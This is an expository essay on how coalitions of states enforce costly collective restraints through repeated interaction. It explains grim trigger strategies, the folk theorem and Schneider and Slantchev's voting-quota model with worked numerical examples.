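# How coalitions of states can enforce costly collective restraints through repeated interaction

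## How restraint can hold without a world government

A collective restraint is a limit that several states adopt together and that requires each to give something up. Familiar examples are caps on greenhouse-gas emissions and ceilings on nuclear arsenals. A limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence would be a newer one. Each state wants the others to keep the limit, but would save money or gain an advantage by breaking it while they do. No court or police force has authority over governments to make them comply.

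Political scientists usually explain this kind of cooperation with the theory of repeated games, which studies players who interact many times. States that expect to keep dealing with one another can threaten to end future cooperation if one of them cheats today. Arthur Stein, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane brought this idea into the study of international relations in the early 1980s. The threat deters only states that care enough about the future, a condition that *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) describes as a long "shadow of the future". One can calculate how much they have to care.

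### Two states and a cap

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose every year whether to keep or exceed a cap on emissions, without seeing the other's choice until the year is over. If both keep the cap, each gets a payoff of 2. If both exceed it, each gets 1. If only one exceeds it, that state gets 3, because it benefits from the other's restraint without giving up anything itself, and the other gets 0. The payoffs, but not the emissions example, come from *Game Theory*, Slantchev's (2004) lecture notes on repeated games.

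| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A exceeds the cap | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the states face this choice only once. A does better by exceeding the cap whatever B does, since it gets 3 rather than 2 if B keeps the cap and 1 rather than 0 if B exceeds it. The same is true for B, so both exceed the cap and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both kept it. This is the prisoners' dilemma. Both states exceeding the cap is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone.

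Suppose the same two states face the choice every year, with no fixed end. Each state values a payoff of 1 next year at δ today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The same payoff a year later is worth δ², and so on. A payoff of 1 every year forever, starting this year, is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose both states follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: keep the cap as long as everyone has kept it, and after any breach exceed it for ever. Write C for the payoff from mutual cooperation, T for the temptation payoff of a lone cheat, and P for the payoff when cooperation has collapsed and each state punishes the other. A state that keeps the cap gets C every year, worth C/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap is at least as good when

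C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ) and collect the terms in δ:

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a state gains in the year it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus C − P, the amount the state loses in each later year. Waiting a few years before cheating does not help, because the state faces the same gain and the same later losses in every year the cap still holds.

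With Slantchev's numbers, the threshold for δ is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.6, the cap holds because keeping it is worth 2/0.4 = 5, while cheating is worth 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5. At δ = 0.4, the cap fails because keeping it is worth about 3.33, while cheating is worth about 3.67.

The threshold depends on how bad the collapse would be. If the payoff without the cap were 1.5 rather than 1, the threshold would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the temptation to cheat had not changed. If nobody would much regret losing a restraint, it is hard to protect by threatening to end it. A smaller temptation lowers the threshold. With T at 2.5 and the other payoffs at their original values, a discount factor of 1/3 is enough.

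### What goes into the discount factor

The value of δ depends on both a state's patience, which may be low if its government faces an election next spring, and the chance that the states will still be dealing with each other next year. Suppose a state would weight next year's payoff at 0.95 for patience alone, but there is a one-in-two chance that war, a change of regime or a new technology will have made the arrangement irrelevant by then. What follows the end of the arrangement is the same whether or not a state cheated, so it drops out of the comparison. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so even two very patient states would fail to hold the cap.

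Laboratory experiments cannot go on forever, so Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, simulated infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemmas with a random rule that decided whether play continued. In such a game, a higher probability of another round gives future payoffs more weight, as greater patience would.

δ also depends on the length of a period. In the calculation above, a state that cheats receives T for one period before the other state responds. If the response takes a year, a state that values each year at 0.95 of the year before has δ = 0.95. If the response takes ten years, δ falls to about 0.6 (0.95^10), even though the state is just as patient as before.

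This argument requires that the states not know when their cooperation will end. If both knew that the cap would lapse for good after year ten, both would exceed it that year, because neither could threaten to withhold future cooperation. Both would foresee this in year nine, so a threat to stop cooperating in year ten would deter neither, and both would exceed the cap in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Slantchev explains that the infinite game represents a situation in which the players do not know exactly when their dealings will end. In practice, cooperation may be possible even when the end is known. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) cites experimental and anecdotal evidence that people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. In theory,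 a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational can be enough to sustain cooperation in such games, since each player then has a reputation to protect.

### Credible threats and too many equilibria

A state's threat deters nobody if others can see that the state would not carry it out. Game theorists therefore require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a stricter standard than a Nash equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by abandoning its strategy after any possible history of play, including one that begins with an unexpected breach.

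Slantchev gives an example of a strategy that fails this requirement. In a "naive" version of grim trigger, a state exceeds the cap forever if the *other* state has broken it, but takes no account of its own breaches. Suppose B breaks the cap once and A begins to punish. Under the strategy, B should go back to keeping the cap, since A had not broken it before then. B would get 0 that year and 1 in each year after. If B kept exceeding the cap instead, it would get 1 straight away. B would therefore not follow the strategy, so the naive version is not subgame perfect.

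The full version of grim trigger repairs this. Any breach, by anyone, sends both states into exceeding the cap for ever. Once that has happened, each state's best reply to the other's excess is its own excess, since 1 beats 0. Neither can gain by departing alone from the punishment. (Both together could gain by calling it off, which is a weakness that subgame perfection does not detect.)

So a patient pair of states can hold the cap, but many other outcomes are also possible, which makes their behavior hard to predict. Exceeding the cap every year remains an equilibrium however patient they are, because a state that expects the other to exceed the cap does better to exceed it too. Many arrangements lie between these extremes. Suppose the states agree that A will keep the cap every year while B may exceed it one year in four. A then averages 1.5 and B averages 2.25. Both averages are higher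 than the 1 that each state would get after a collapse, so sufficiently patient states can sustain this unequal deal with the same threat that sustains the fair one. B could raise its average to just under 2.5 before A would do as well by letting the cap collapse.

The general result is called the folk theorem. In the version that James Friedman proved in 1971, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives every player more than it would get in some equilibrium of the one-shot game. The threat is a permanent return to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to any achievable payoffs above each player's minimax level, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. Their proof covers all two-player games. With more players, it requires a technical condition that makes it possible to reward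 those who punish, since punishing can leave them worse off.

Slantchev writes that "almost anything can happen" if the players are patient enough, and he finds it troubling that game theory offers no mechanism for choosing among the equilibria. Economists tend to pick an efficient and symmetric one and argue that people will coordinate on it, a justification he acknowledges comes from outside the theory. A high discount factor δ therefore makes a cap possible but does not make it likely. The conclusion for impatient players is much firmer. In the prisoners' dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, permanent defection is the only equilibrium at any δ below 1/2.

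### States that want the restraint and states that do not

In the prisoners' dilemma, both states want the cap, and the only problem is that each would like the other to bear the burden. In international politics, states rarely all want the same outcome. When the World Trade Organization admits a new member, existing members that trade heavily with it gain, while those whose exporters must compete with it lose. A peacekeeping mission may harm a government with interests in the country concerned. Schneider and Slantchev, who give both examples, conclude that cooperation poses two problems, because supporters of a common action may free-ride on each other and must also deal with the states that would rather stop it.

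The model has N states, each with one unit of resource per period. In each period a possible collective action comes up, such as a cap. Each state can spend any part of its unit for or against the action, and it keeps the rest. The action succeeds if total spending for it exceeds total spending against it by at least θ, which can be thought of as the resources the action requires. If it succeeds, each supporter gains a and each opponent loses a, so a supporter that spent x ends the period with 1 − x + a, and an opponent that spent y ends with 1 − y − a. If it fails, each state has only what it did not spend.

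Schneider and Slantchev assume that a is at least 2, so that a state would willingly give up its whole unit if doing so alone secured the outcome it wanted. They also assume that θ is greater than 1, so that no state can carry out the action alone, and at most N, so that all of them together can.

In each period, every state first learns privately whether it is a supporter or an opponent. It is a supporter with probability p, independently of the other states and of its own past. The states then vote. Voting costs nothing and is not binding, so a state may vote yes and then refuse to pay, or vote no to look like an opponent. After the vote, all states decide simultaneously how much to spend. A period is any occasion on which the members face a new decision, and some organisations have several in a day.

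The assumption that a state's preferences are drawn independently in each period deserves scrutiny. Schneider and Slantchev defend it by pointing to organisations that deal with a changing stream of issues. A government may back the bailout of one country and oppose the bailout of another two years later, or change its view because a new coalition has come to power at home. The assumption is harder to accept for a single standing restraint, since a state with large coal reserves that opposes an emissions cap this year will probably oppose it next year. Schneider and Slantchev reply in a footnote that preferences which persist for several periods would raise the discount factor that cooperation requires but would not otherwise alter the results. That seems right for preferences that eventually change, but it cannot be right for permanent opposition. The model applies to states that expect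 to be on the winning side some of the time. A state that will oppose every action for ever has nothing to gain from future cooperation, so the threat of ending cooperation would not deter it, however patient it was.

### How much support justifies an action

Before asking what states will do, it helps to know what would be best for them taken together. Let S be the number of supporters. If the action does not take place and nobody wastes anything, each state keeps its unit and total welfare is N. If the action takes place at exact cost, the S supporters gain a each, the N − S opponents lose a each, and someone pays θ. Total welfare is then

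N + aS − a(N − S) − θ = N + a(2S − N) − θ.

The action is worth taking when this is at least N, that is, when a(2S − N) ≥ θ. Solving for S gives S ≥ (N + θ/a)/2. The number of supporters is a whole number, so the smallest that will do is

Q* = ⌈(N + θ/a)/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Schneider and Slantchev call this the social optimum. It makes a natural benchmark for a quota, the number of yes votes at which an organisation agrees to act.

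The formula means that supporters must outnumber opponents by at least θ/a, the cost of the action divided by what one state gains from it. If this ratio is small, a bare majority is enough. In the example that Schneider and Slantchev use for their graphs, with 20 states, a = 3 and θ = 11, the formula gives a threshold of 11.83, so the action is worthwhile with 12 or more supporters. Requiring all 20 states to agree would rule out the many worthwhile actions that have 12 to 19 supporters.

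A smaller case is easier to follow by hand and can also be used in the later calculations. Suppose there are N = 5 states, and the action costs θ = 3 and is worth a = 4 to a supporter and −4 to an opponent. Then Q* = ⌈(5 + 0.75)/2⌉ = ⌈2.875⌉ = 3.

| Supporters | Opponents | Total welfare with the action | Total welfare without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 5 |
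| 5 | 0 | 22 | 5 |

With three supporters the gain is slim, 6 against 5. If the cost rose from 3 to 4.5, three supporters would no longer be enough and Q* would be 4.

Total welfare does not depend on who pays. If the three supporters pay 1 each, they end with 4 each and the two opponents with −3 each, for a total of 6. If all five states pay 0.6, the supporters end with 4.4 each and the opponents with −3.6 each, which also totals 6. The opponents would have had 1 each without the action, so they lose heavily either way, and the total welfare does not compensate them. A state might still accept the rule because it chooses the rule before it knows which side it will be on. All states have the same chance of being supporters in future, so a rule that raises the expected total also raises each state's expected payoff.

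### Why the vote fails when states meet only once

Suppose the five states meet only once, and three of them turn out to be supporters. The action is worth taking, but nobody can count on it happening. Schneider and Slantchev's Proposition 1 shows that unless every state is a supporter, the one-shot game has no equilibrium in which the action is certain to take place, and in its only equilibrium without randomisation, every state keeps its own resource.

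To prove this, suppose there is an equilibrium in which the action is certain to take place. The opponents must be spending nothing, because any opponent spending in vain would do better to keep its money. The supporters must then be spending exactly θ, because if they were spending more, one of them could reduce its payment without endangering the action. But any opponent could then stop the action with a tiny payment, so the opponents would not all spend nothing, and no such equilibrium can exist.

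In the running example, the three supporters each put in their whole unit, which gives them a lead of exactly 3. An opponent that does nothing ends with 1 − 4 = −3. If it uses 0.01 to oppose the action, the supporters' lead drops to 2.99, the action fails, and the opponent keeps 0.99, an improvement of 3.99. The supporters have then used everything and gained nothing. They can foresee this, so they keep their resources too.

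Spending more than the bare cost, to leave a margin that opponents cannot overcome, does not produce an equilibrium either. Three supporters do not have enough units to do this, but four do. If they spend all 4 of their units, the lone opponent's single unit cannot bring the lead below 3. The opponent, knowing that it is beaten, spends nothing. Each supporter then sees that the group is spending 4 on an action that costs 3, and wants to cut its own contribution. Once the margin is gone, the opponent can again block the action by spending little. The states therefore cannot be sure of getting the action, even though with four supporters it would raise total welfare from 5 to 14.

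In the exceptional case where all five states are supporters, each can contribute 0.6, and none has a reason to hold back, because withholding its share would sink the action and lose that state a benefit of 4. When contributions add up to exactly what the action requires, every contributor is indispensable, so supporters who have agreed to contribute have no incentive to cheat one another. The one-shot game fails because of the opponent with its hundredth of a unit. But unanimous support is rare. If each state has a 60 per cent chance of being a supporter, all five agree about 8 per cent of the time.

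Voting does not help either, even if every state votes honestly. Honest votes would reveal each state's preferences, but the argument above already applies to states that know each other's preferences. If a vote is not binding, each state remains as free to block, or to refuse payment, as it was before.

There may be other equilibria, in which states randomise over how much to spend. Schneider and Slantchev show that these are wasteful, because worthwhile actions sometimes fail and each side sometimes spends resources and still loses. They illustrate this with the dispute between the European Union and the United States over genetically modified crops. The EU regulated such crops on its own initiative, and American sales of modified corn to the EU fell from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. The United States attacked the rules as protection for European farmers and opened a dispute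 at the World Trade Organization. It also threatened to cut off aid to African governments unless they dropped their own restrictions. When Egypt withdrew its initial support for the American complaint, the United States pulled out of talks on a free trade agreement.

The EU spent heavily as well. It paid for institution-building in African countries to offset the aid they stood to lose, threatened to ban farm imports from countries that used genetically modified crops, and attached conditions to the trade benefits it offered poorer countries. It also promoted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty built on the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict a product before its risks are certain. The United States defended a standard of "sound science" instead. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (Schneider and Urpelainen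 2013) found that other countries' decisions on ratifying the protocol reflected their relations with the two powers and how much they depended on them.

The United States never had to contribute to the protocol, but it still lost exports, so it had reason to fight rather than merely stay away. Schneider and Slantchev suggest that the interested countries could have cooperated by voting, for example in the World Trade Organization, and letting the required majority prevail. They suspect that the United States would then have dropped its complaint, because so many countries had sided with the EU. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and the episode illustrates the model rather than testing it. They give a figure for the lost corn trade but not for what the two sides spent fighting each other.

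Since keeping one's resource is an equilibrium of a single round, keeping it in every round is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the value of δ. Each state then gets 1 per period forever, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. This outcome can serve as the punishment in a grim trigger strategy, in which the states stop cooperating for good if an action ever fails after a sufficient vote or goes ahead without one. Schneider and Slantchev choose this severe threat because any arrangement that fails under it would also fail under a milder one.

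An opponent in the running example can still save itself 4 today by spending a hundredth of a unit. But it will then have 1 in every later period, including those when it would have been a supporter and wanted the others to stand aside. Whether this prospect restrains it depends on its discount factor and on whether the organisation's rules make every member pay for an action or only the supporters.

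## Coalitions in which only supporters pay

One simple rule is that the states that want an action pay for it. Schneider and Slantchev call an organisation with this rule a coalition of the willing. One of their examples is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers of the nineteenth century consulted formally, but only the interested parties carried out what they had agreed. United Nations peacekeeping works partly this way, since governments that favour a mission can contribute more than their assessed share.

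Opponents pay nothing under this rule but may still resist, as in the dispute over modified crops. The United States owes nothing to the International Criminal Court, yet it tried hard to negotiate agreements under which other countries would not surrender American soldiers to the court. A coalition of the willing therefore still has to restrain its opponents, and it has to get supporters to admit their support even though they will then have to pay.

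### From the vote to the payment

The states agree at the outset on a permanent quota Q. If fewer than Q states vote yes in a given period, no state pays anything. If at least Q states vote yes, they split the cost θ equally, so each of the q supporters pays θ/q. The states that voted no keep their unit. The states enforce these rules through the threat of grim trigger.

In the running example, with five states, θ = 3 and a = 4, suppose the quota is 3 and four states vote yes. Each of the four pays 0.75 and ends the period with 1 − 0.75 + 4 = 4.25, while the opponent ends with 1 − 4 = −3. If only three states vote yes, each pays its whole unit.

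The quota can never be lower than θ, because each supporter has only one unit to give. If the action required 3.5 units, it would still raise total welfare by 0.5 with three supporters, but they could give only 3 units, so the quota would have to be 4.

The punishment depends only on whether the outcome matched the vote, so the states do not have to agree on who was at fault. But it falls on every state, including those that kept to the rules.

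### The possible breaches

A state can depart from these rules when it votes or when it spends.

| Breach | Can the others see it? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent spends to block an approved action | Yes | The threat to end cooperation |
| A supporter votes yes and then does not pay | Yes | The action it wants would fail |
| Supporters carry out an action that missed the quota | Yes | The threat to end cooperation |
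| An opponent votes yes and then does not pay | Yes | The threat to end cooperation |
| An opponent votes yes and pays | No | It would pay for an action it dislikes |
| A supporter votes no to avoid paying | No | Only a suitable quota |

Supporters who have voted yes are not a problem, because their payments add up to exactly θ and withholding one would sink the action.

Supporters might also go ahead without enough votes. If the quota were 4 and three states voted yes, those three could still contribute 1 each and gain 3 each that period. No single state could do this, but Schneider and Slantchev check that the threat would also deter the group. It does whenever it deters an opponent from blocking, because an opponent that blocks avoids a loss of a, while a supporter that helps impose the action gains only a − θ/q.

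An opponent could also vote yes, so that the others counted on its contribution, and then withhold it. The action would fail, just as if the opponent had spent a hundredth of a unit opposing it. The others would see this and stop cooperating.

The terms of the arrangement depend on the two remaining breaches, in which an opponent blocks or a supporter hides its support. Schneider and Slantchev's Proposition 2 therefore sets two conditions for a coalition of the willing with an affordable quota. The states must be patient enough, and no supporter may gain by hiding its support. Patience deters opponents from blocking but does not deter supporters from hiding.

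### How patient the opponents must be

An opponent that blocks avoids a loss of *a* today but gives up what cooperation would have brought it in later periods. Schneider and Slantchev write this per-period gain from cooperation as ζw(Q), where w stands for "willing". It equals a state's average payoff under the arrangement, calculated before the state knows which side it will be on, minus the 1 it would get by keeping its unit.

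To calculate it, take one state and let f(k) be the probability that exactly k of the other N − 1 states are supporters. Each state is a supporter with probability p, so

f(k) = [(N − 1)! / (k!(N − 1 − k)!)] · pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ.

Their Proposition A2 then gives

ζw(Q) = p(a − θ/Q) · f(Q − 1) + Σ [(2p − 1)a − pθ/(k + 1)] · f(k),

where the sum runs from k = Q to k = N − 1.

The first term covers the case in which exactly Q − 1 other states are supporters. The action then takes place only if this state also supports it, in which case the state gains a and pays θ/Q. The sum covers the cases in which the others reach the quota without this state, so the action takes place whether or not it is a supporter. The state gains a with probability p and loses a with probability 1 − p, for an expected gain of (2p − 1)a, and if it is a supporter it also pays its share.

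An opponent that blocks today loses ζw(Q) in every period from the next one on, a stream worth δζw(Q)/(1 − δ). It therefore lets the action go ahead when a ≤ δζw(Q)/(1 − δ), or

δ ≥ a/(a + ζw(Q)).

The five-state figures below come from applying these formulas to the running example and are not in Schneider and Slantchev's article. Suppose p is 0.5 and the quota is 3.

| Supporters among the other four | Probability | Average gain to this state | Contribution to ζw |
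|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3750 | 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.2500 | −0.5 × 0.75 = −0.375 | −0.0938 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 | −0.0188 |

The total is 0.45, which can be checked more quickly using total welfare. The action raises total welfare by 1, 9 or 17 when it has three, four or five supporters, and these cases have probabilities of 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. The average rise is 2.25, and a fifth of that is 0.45.

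All of a state's gain comes from the periods in which its own vote decides the outcome. When the others reach the quota without it, a state equally likely to be on either side gains nothing on average from the outcome and sometimes has to pay.

The threshold discount factor is 4/4.45, or 0.899. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.45/0.1 = 4.05 to an opponent, slightly more than the 4 it could save by blocking. At δ = 0.85, future cooperation is worth only 2.55, so the opponent blocks.

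How often states decide can determine whether the arrangement holds, because longer periods between decisions lower δ. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, deciding every two years gives a δ of 0.9025, which is high enough to sustain the arrangement. Deciding every three years gives 0.857, which is too low.

The threshold is far higher when support is rare, because an opponent loses very little by wrecking an organisation that hardly ever acts. If each state has a one-in-five chance of being a supporter, the quota of 3 is seldom reached, ζw falls to 0.023, and the threshold rises to 0.994.

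### The supporter that hides

A supporter that votes no and keeps its unit looks the same to other states as an honest opponent, so they cannot punish one without also punishing the other. If they punished every state that voted no, opponents would have reason to vote yes, and states could no longer tell from the vote who wanted the action. Schneider and Slantchev conclude that no threat can solve this problem and that supporters must tell the truth voluntarily.

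A supporter will do so if its vote is likely enough to matter. Suppose the other states vote honestly. If exactly Q − 1 of them vote yes, this supporter's vote is decisive, and voting yes secures an action worth a. If more of them vote yes, the action goes ahead anyway, and voting yes only adds this state to the list of payers. If fewer do, its vote changes nothing and costs nothing. Honesty is therefore worthwhile when

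a · f(Q − 1) ≥ Σ [θ/(k + 1)] · f(k),

where the sum now runs from k = Q − 1 to k = N − 1. This is the sincerity constraint. The left side is the value of the action multiplied by the chance that this state's vote is decisive, and the right side is what the state can expect to pay if it votes yes.

The discount factor does not appear in the constraint because nobody discovers the lie, so lying today does not change a state's future payoffs. A very patient state therefore has as much reason to lie as an impatient one.

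At p = 0.5 and a quota of 3, the constraint holds easily in the running example. The left side is 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, and the right side is 0.6. At p = 0.8, the same quota fails:

| Supporters among the other four | Probability | Payment after a yes vote | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1536 | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.4096 | 0.75 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.4096 | 0.60 | 0.246 |

The expected payments add up to 0.707, which is more than the benefit of a yes vote, 4 × 0.1536 = 0.614. A supporter would do better to vote no and hope that three others vote yes, which would happen about 82 per cent of the time. Every supporter can make the same calculation, so they cannot all be expected to vote honestly.

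With a quota of 4, a supporter that votes no can no longer count on the others to pass the action. Its vote is decisive when exactly three of the others are supporters, which happens with probability 0.4096. The benefit of honesty rises to 1.638, and the expected payment falls to 0.553 because the state never pays when only two others support the action, so the constraint holds again. ζw(4) is 1.851, which gives a threshold discount factor of 4/5.851, or 0.684.

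The higher quota sometimes blocks the action when it would raise total welfare. At p = 0.8, this happens in about 20 per cent of periods, when exactly three of the five states are supporters. The loss is small in this example because three supporters produce a total gain of only 1. If the states could rely on honest votes with a quota of 3, each would gain 1.892 per period rather than 1.851.

### Why wider support raises the quota

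Schneider and Slantchev prove in Lemma A1 that this holds in general. The best quota for a coalition of the willing is the socially optimal quota Q*, provided that Q* supporters could afford the action and would vote honestly. Otherwise, it is the smallest higher number that meets both conditions. As p rises, this number increases one step at a time and never falls.

They attribute the steps to free riding, which becomes more tempting as wider support makes any one vote less likely to be decisive. A higher quota makes the action less likely to go ahead without a given state's vote, and so removes the temptation until p rises further.

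The sincerity constraint depends on how often a vote is decisive relative to how often it is superfluous, not just on how often it is decisive. Wider support always shifts this balance towards superfluous votes. In the running example with a quota of 3, a vote is decisive with probability 0.1536 at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. At 0.2, however, the others seldom reach the quota by themselves, so a supporter rarely pays for an action that would have happened anyway. The expected payment is only 0.174, and the constraint holds comfortably. At 0.8, the others reach the quota by themselves most of the time.

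There is always a quota that leads supporters to vote honestly, because a unanimity rule does. If every state must vote yes, a supporter cannot get the action while hiding its support, and it never pays for an action that would have gone ahead without its vote.

Schneider and Slantchev illustrate the lemma with a graph for 20 states, a = 3 and θ = 11. The optimal quota begins at the social optimum, which is 12, and then climbs away from it in steps. Solving their constraint for these values shows where the steps fall:

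| Probability that a state is a supporter | Optimal quota |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.598 | 12 |
| 0.598 to 0.663 | 13 |
| 0.663 to 0.727 | 14 |
| 0.727 to 0.788 | 15 |
| 0.788 to 0.846 | 16 |
| 0.846 to 0.901 | 17 |
| 0.901 to 0.950 | 18 |
| 0.950 to 0.988 | 19 |
| Above 0.988 | 20 |

The losses are larger with 20 states than with five. At p = 0.8, the quota is 16, although the action is worth taking with 12 supporters. The organisation therefore passes up a worthwhile action in about 36 per cent of periods, when it has between 12 and 15 supporters. The states lose about a fifth of what they could have gained with honest votes and a quota of 12. At p = 0.99, the organisation needs unanimity, and at least one state objects in about 18 per cent of periods.

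The institution becomes less efficient as more states are likely to support the action, which Schneider and Slantchev call somewhat paradoxical. Wider support can even leave the states worse off in absolute terms. In the five-state example, when p rises from 0.95 to 0.97, the quota rises from 4 to 5 and each state's gain per period falls from 2.997 to 2.920.

Groups with no opponents to restrain face a related problem. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups that need costly participation from some fraction of their members to succeed, where members have private information. They look for the best arrangement that gives members reason to report this information honestly and follow instructions. In very large groups, a simple organisation of volunteers comes close to the best possible. Whether such a group almost always succeeds or almost always fails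 depends on how quickly the required fraction shrinks as the group grows.

### How much depends on total collapse

The thresholds of 0.899 and 0.684 assume that after a breach the states never act together again. But the five states could still carry out an action that all of them supported, because unanimous supporters have no reason to cheat even in a single round. In a footnote, Schneider and Slantchev describe this milder outcome, in which the states go on voting honestly after a breach, share the cost equally when everyone votes yes, and otherwise keep their resources. They acknowledge that it would leave every state better off than never acting together again.

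They set it aside because they want the most severe threat and because they see no reason why states should keep listening to one another once the institution has failed.

The threshold is higher if states continue to take unanimous actions after a breach. At p = 0.5, these actions are worth 0.106 per period to each state. A state that breaches therefore loses 0.344 per period rather than 0.45, and the threshold rises from 0.899 to 0.921. At p = 0.8, unanimity is much more common and these actions are worth 1.114. The loss from a breach falls from 1.851 to 0.737, and the threshold rises from 0.684 to 0.844. The low threshold at p = 0.8 thus depends heavily on the states' willingness to give up even actions they all agree on.

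### Judging a state by its voting record

Other states cannot distinguish a hidden supporter from an honest opponent in a single period, but they may be able to over many periods. If p is 0.8, an honest state votes yes in about 80 of every 100 decisions and very rarely in fewer than 68. A state that concealed its support half the time would vote yes about 40 times, giving the others good reason to suspect it.

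Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show how a group can use this regularity. In one of their examples, two people choose repeatedly between two options, and each may care strongly or weakly about the result. If each decision were separate, both would always claim to care strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein instead give each person a budget that allows each claim only as often as it should be true on average. Someone who exaggerates on a minor matter has one fewer strong claim left for an important one. They prove that, as the number of linked decisions grows, the gain from lying vanishes and the results approach efficiency.

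The same device would work for the five states at p = 0.8. Suppose each state must vote yes in 80 of every 100 decisions, the quota is 3, and the other states vote honestly. A supporter that hides in one decision must then vote yes in another decision that it opposes. Ignoring discounting, it can expect to pay as much as before, because it casts the same number of yes votes. But it has voted against its own interest twice, with an expected loss of 0.614 each time. Hiding would leave it 1.229 worse off, so the quota could stay at the social optimum of 3.

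Jackson and Sonnenschein's participants announce their preferences on all the decisions together, and a mechanism then carries out the results. States learn their preferences one decision at a time, and nobody can hold them to a budget. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, deal with both difficulties. They use a running statistical test of whether each player's reports look truthful. If a player fails, the others replace its later reports with randomly generated ones that have the right frequencies. If a player refuses to act on the result, the others punish it temporarily, and those who carried out the punishment then receive a larger share of the gains. Escobar and Toikka prove that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to an efficient outcome in this way.

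Their model has a finite number of possible actions, so the states would have to choose their spending from a fixed list of amounts. The voting model otherwise fits their assumptions well, since each state knows its own payoff, preferences are independent across states, and everyone can observe what the others spend. They note that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin had already proved a similar result in 1994 for preferences drawn afresh each period, as in the voting model. Schneider and Slantchev's claim that no threat can deter hidden free riding is therefore too strong if it covers every possible strategy, but it is correct for the kind of threat they study, which responds only to what happens in the current period.

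Using voting records is more elaborate than raising the quota, and also more demanding. The states have to know how often each of them should be a supporter, or they will mistake a government that honestly objects more often than the others for one that is cheating. Preferences also have to change over time, since Escobar and Toikka point out that when they are fixed, even very patient players may fall short of efficiency. Their result applies as the discount factor approaches 1, and it doesn't give a value that would be enough. By contrast, raising the quota to 4 at p = 0.8 requires a discount factor of only 0.684 and lowers each of the five states' gain by 0.041 per period. The case for using voting records is stronger with 20 states, because at p = 0.8 a return to the socially optimal quota would raise each state's gain from about 1.00 to 1.25 per period.

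## Universal organisations in which every member pays

A coalition of the willing has to raise its quota because a supporter can avoid contributing by voting no. An organisation can remove this temptation by requiring every member to contribute once enough have voted for an action, including those that voted against it. Schneider and Slantchev call this universal burden-sharing. Members of the World Trade Organization have to implement a new rule whatever position they took in the negotiations, and the European Union expects the same of its members in environmental policy and the common market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause, which obliged every ally to respond in some way, though not necessarily with troops. Schneider and Slantchev suggest that the International Whaling Commission may be the clearest example.

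### Why supporters have nothing to hide

As before, the states agree on a permanent quota Q. If at least Q of them vote yes, each of the N members pays x = θ/N; otherwise nobody pays. In the running example, with five states, θ = 3 and a = 4, each member would pay 0.6.

Suppose the quota is 3. A supporter's payoff depends on its own vote and on how many of the other four states vote yes:

| Yes votes among the other four | Payoff if it votes yes | Payoff if it votes no |
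|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A supporter never gains by voting no. If the others reach the quota by themselves, it pays 0.6 however it voted, and if they fall one short, its no vote blocks an action worth far more to it than its share. An opponent has no reason to lie either, since a yes vote could only lower its payoff from 1 to 1 − 0.6 − 4 = −3.6.

These comparisons do not depend on p, the probability that a state is a supporter. Unlike in a coalition of the willing, wider support does not make hiding more attractive, because the others cannot fund the action without the hidden supporter's money. A member can still avoid its share by refusing to pay after the vote, but the others would see that. A supporter that refused would also make the action fail, because the contributions add up to exactly θ, and so it would lose 4 to save 0.6.

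When members vote honestly, the vote shows how many of them support the action, so an organisation with the socially optimal quota Q* acts exactly when the action raises total welfare. The probability p affects how often, say, three members support the action, but not whether three are enough to justify it. Q* is therefore the best quota for a universal organisation at every p, as Schneider and Slantchev show in Lemma A2. In their example with 20 states, Q* stays at 12, while the best quota for a coalition of the willing rises from 12 to 20 as support widens.

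Charging every member also makes some actions feasible at a lower quota. If the action in the five-state example cost 3.5 units, a coalition of the willing would need four supporters, but a universal organisation could act with three because all five members would pay 0.7 units each.

### The choice facing an outvoted opponent

The drawback is that an opponent that loses the vote must help pay for an action that harms it. If it complies, it ends the period with 1 − x − a. If it keeps its unit, the contributions fall short of θ, the action fails, and it ends the period with 1, without spending anything on resistance. Breaking the rules therefore gains it a + x, the harm it escapes plus the share it saves. In the running example, this is 4.6, compared with 4 for an opponent that blocks a coalition of the willing.

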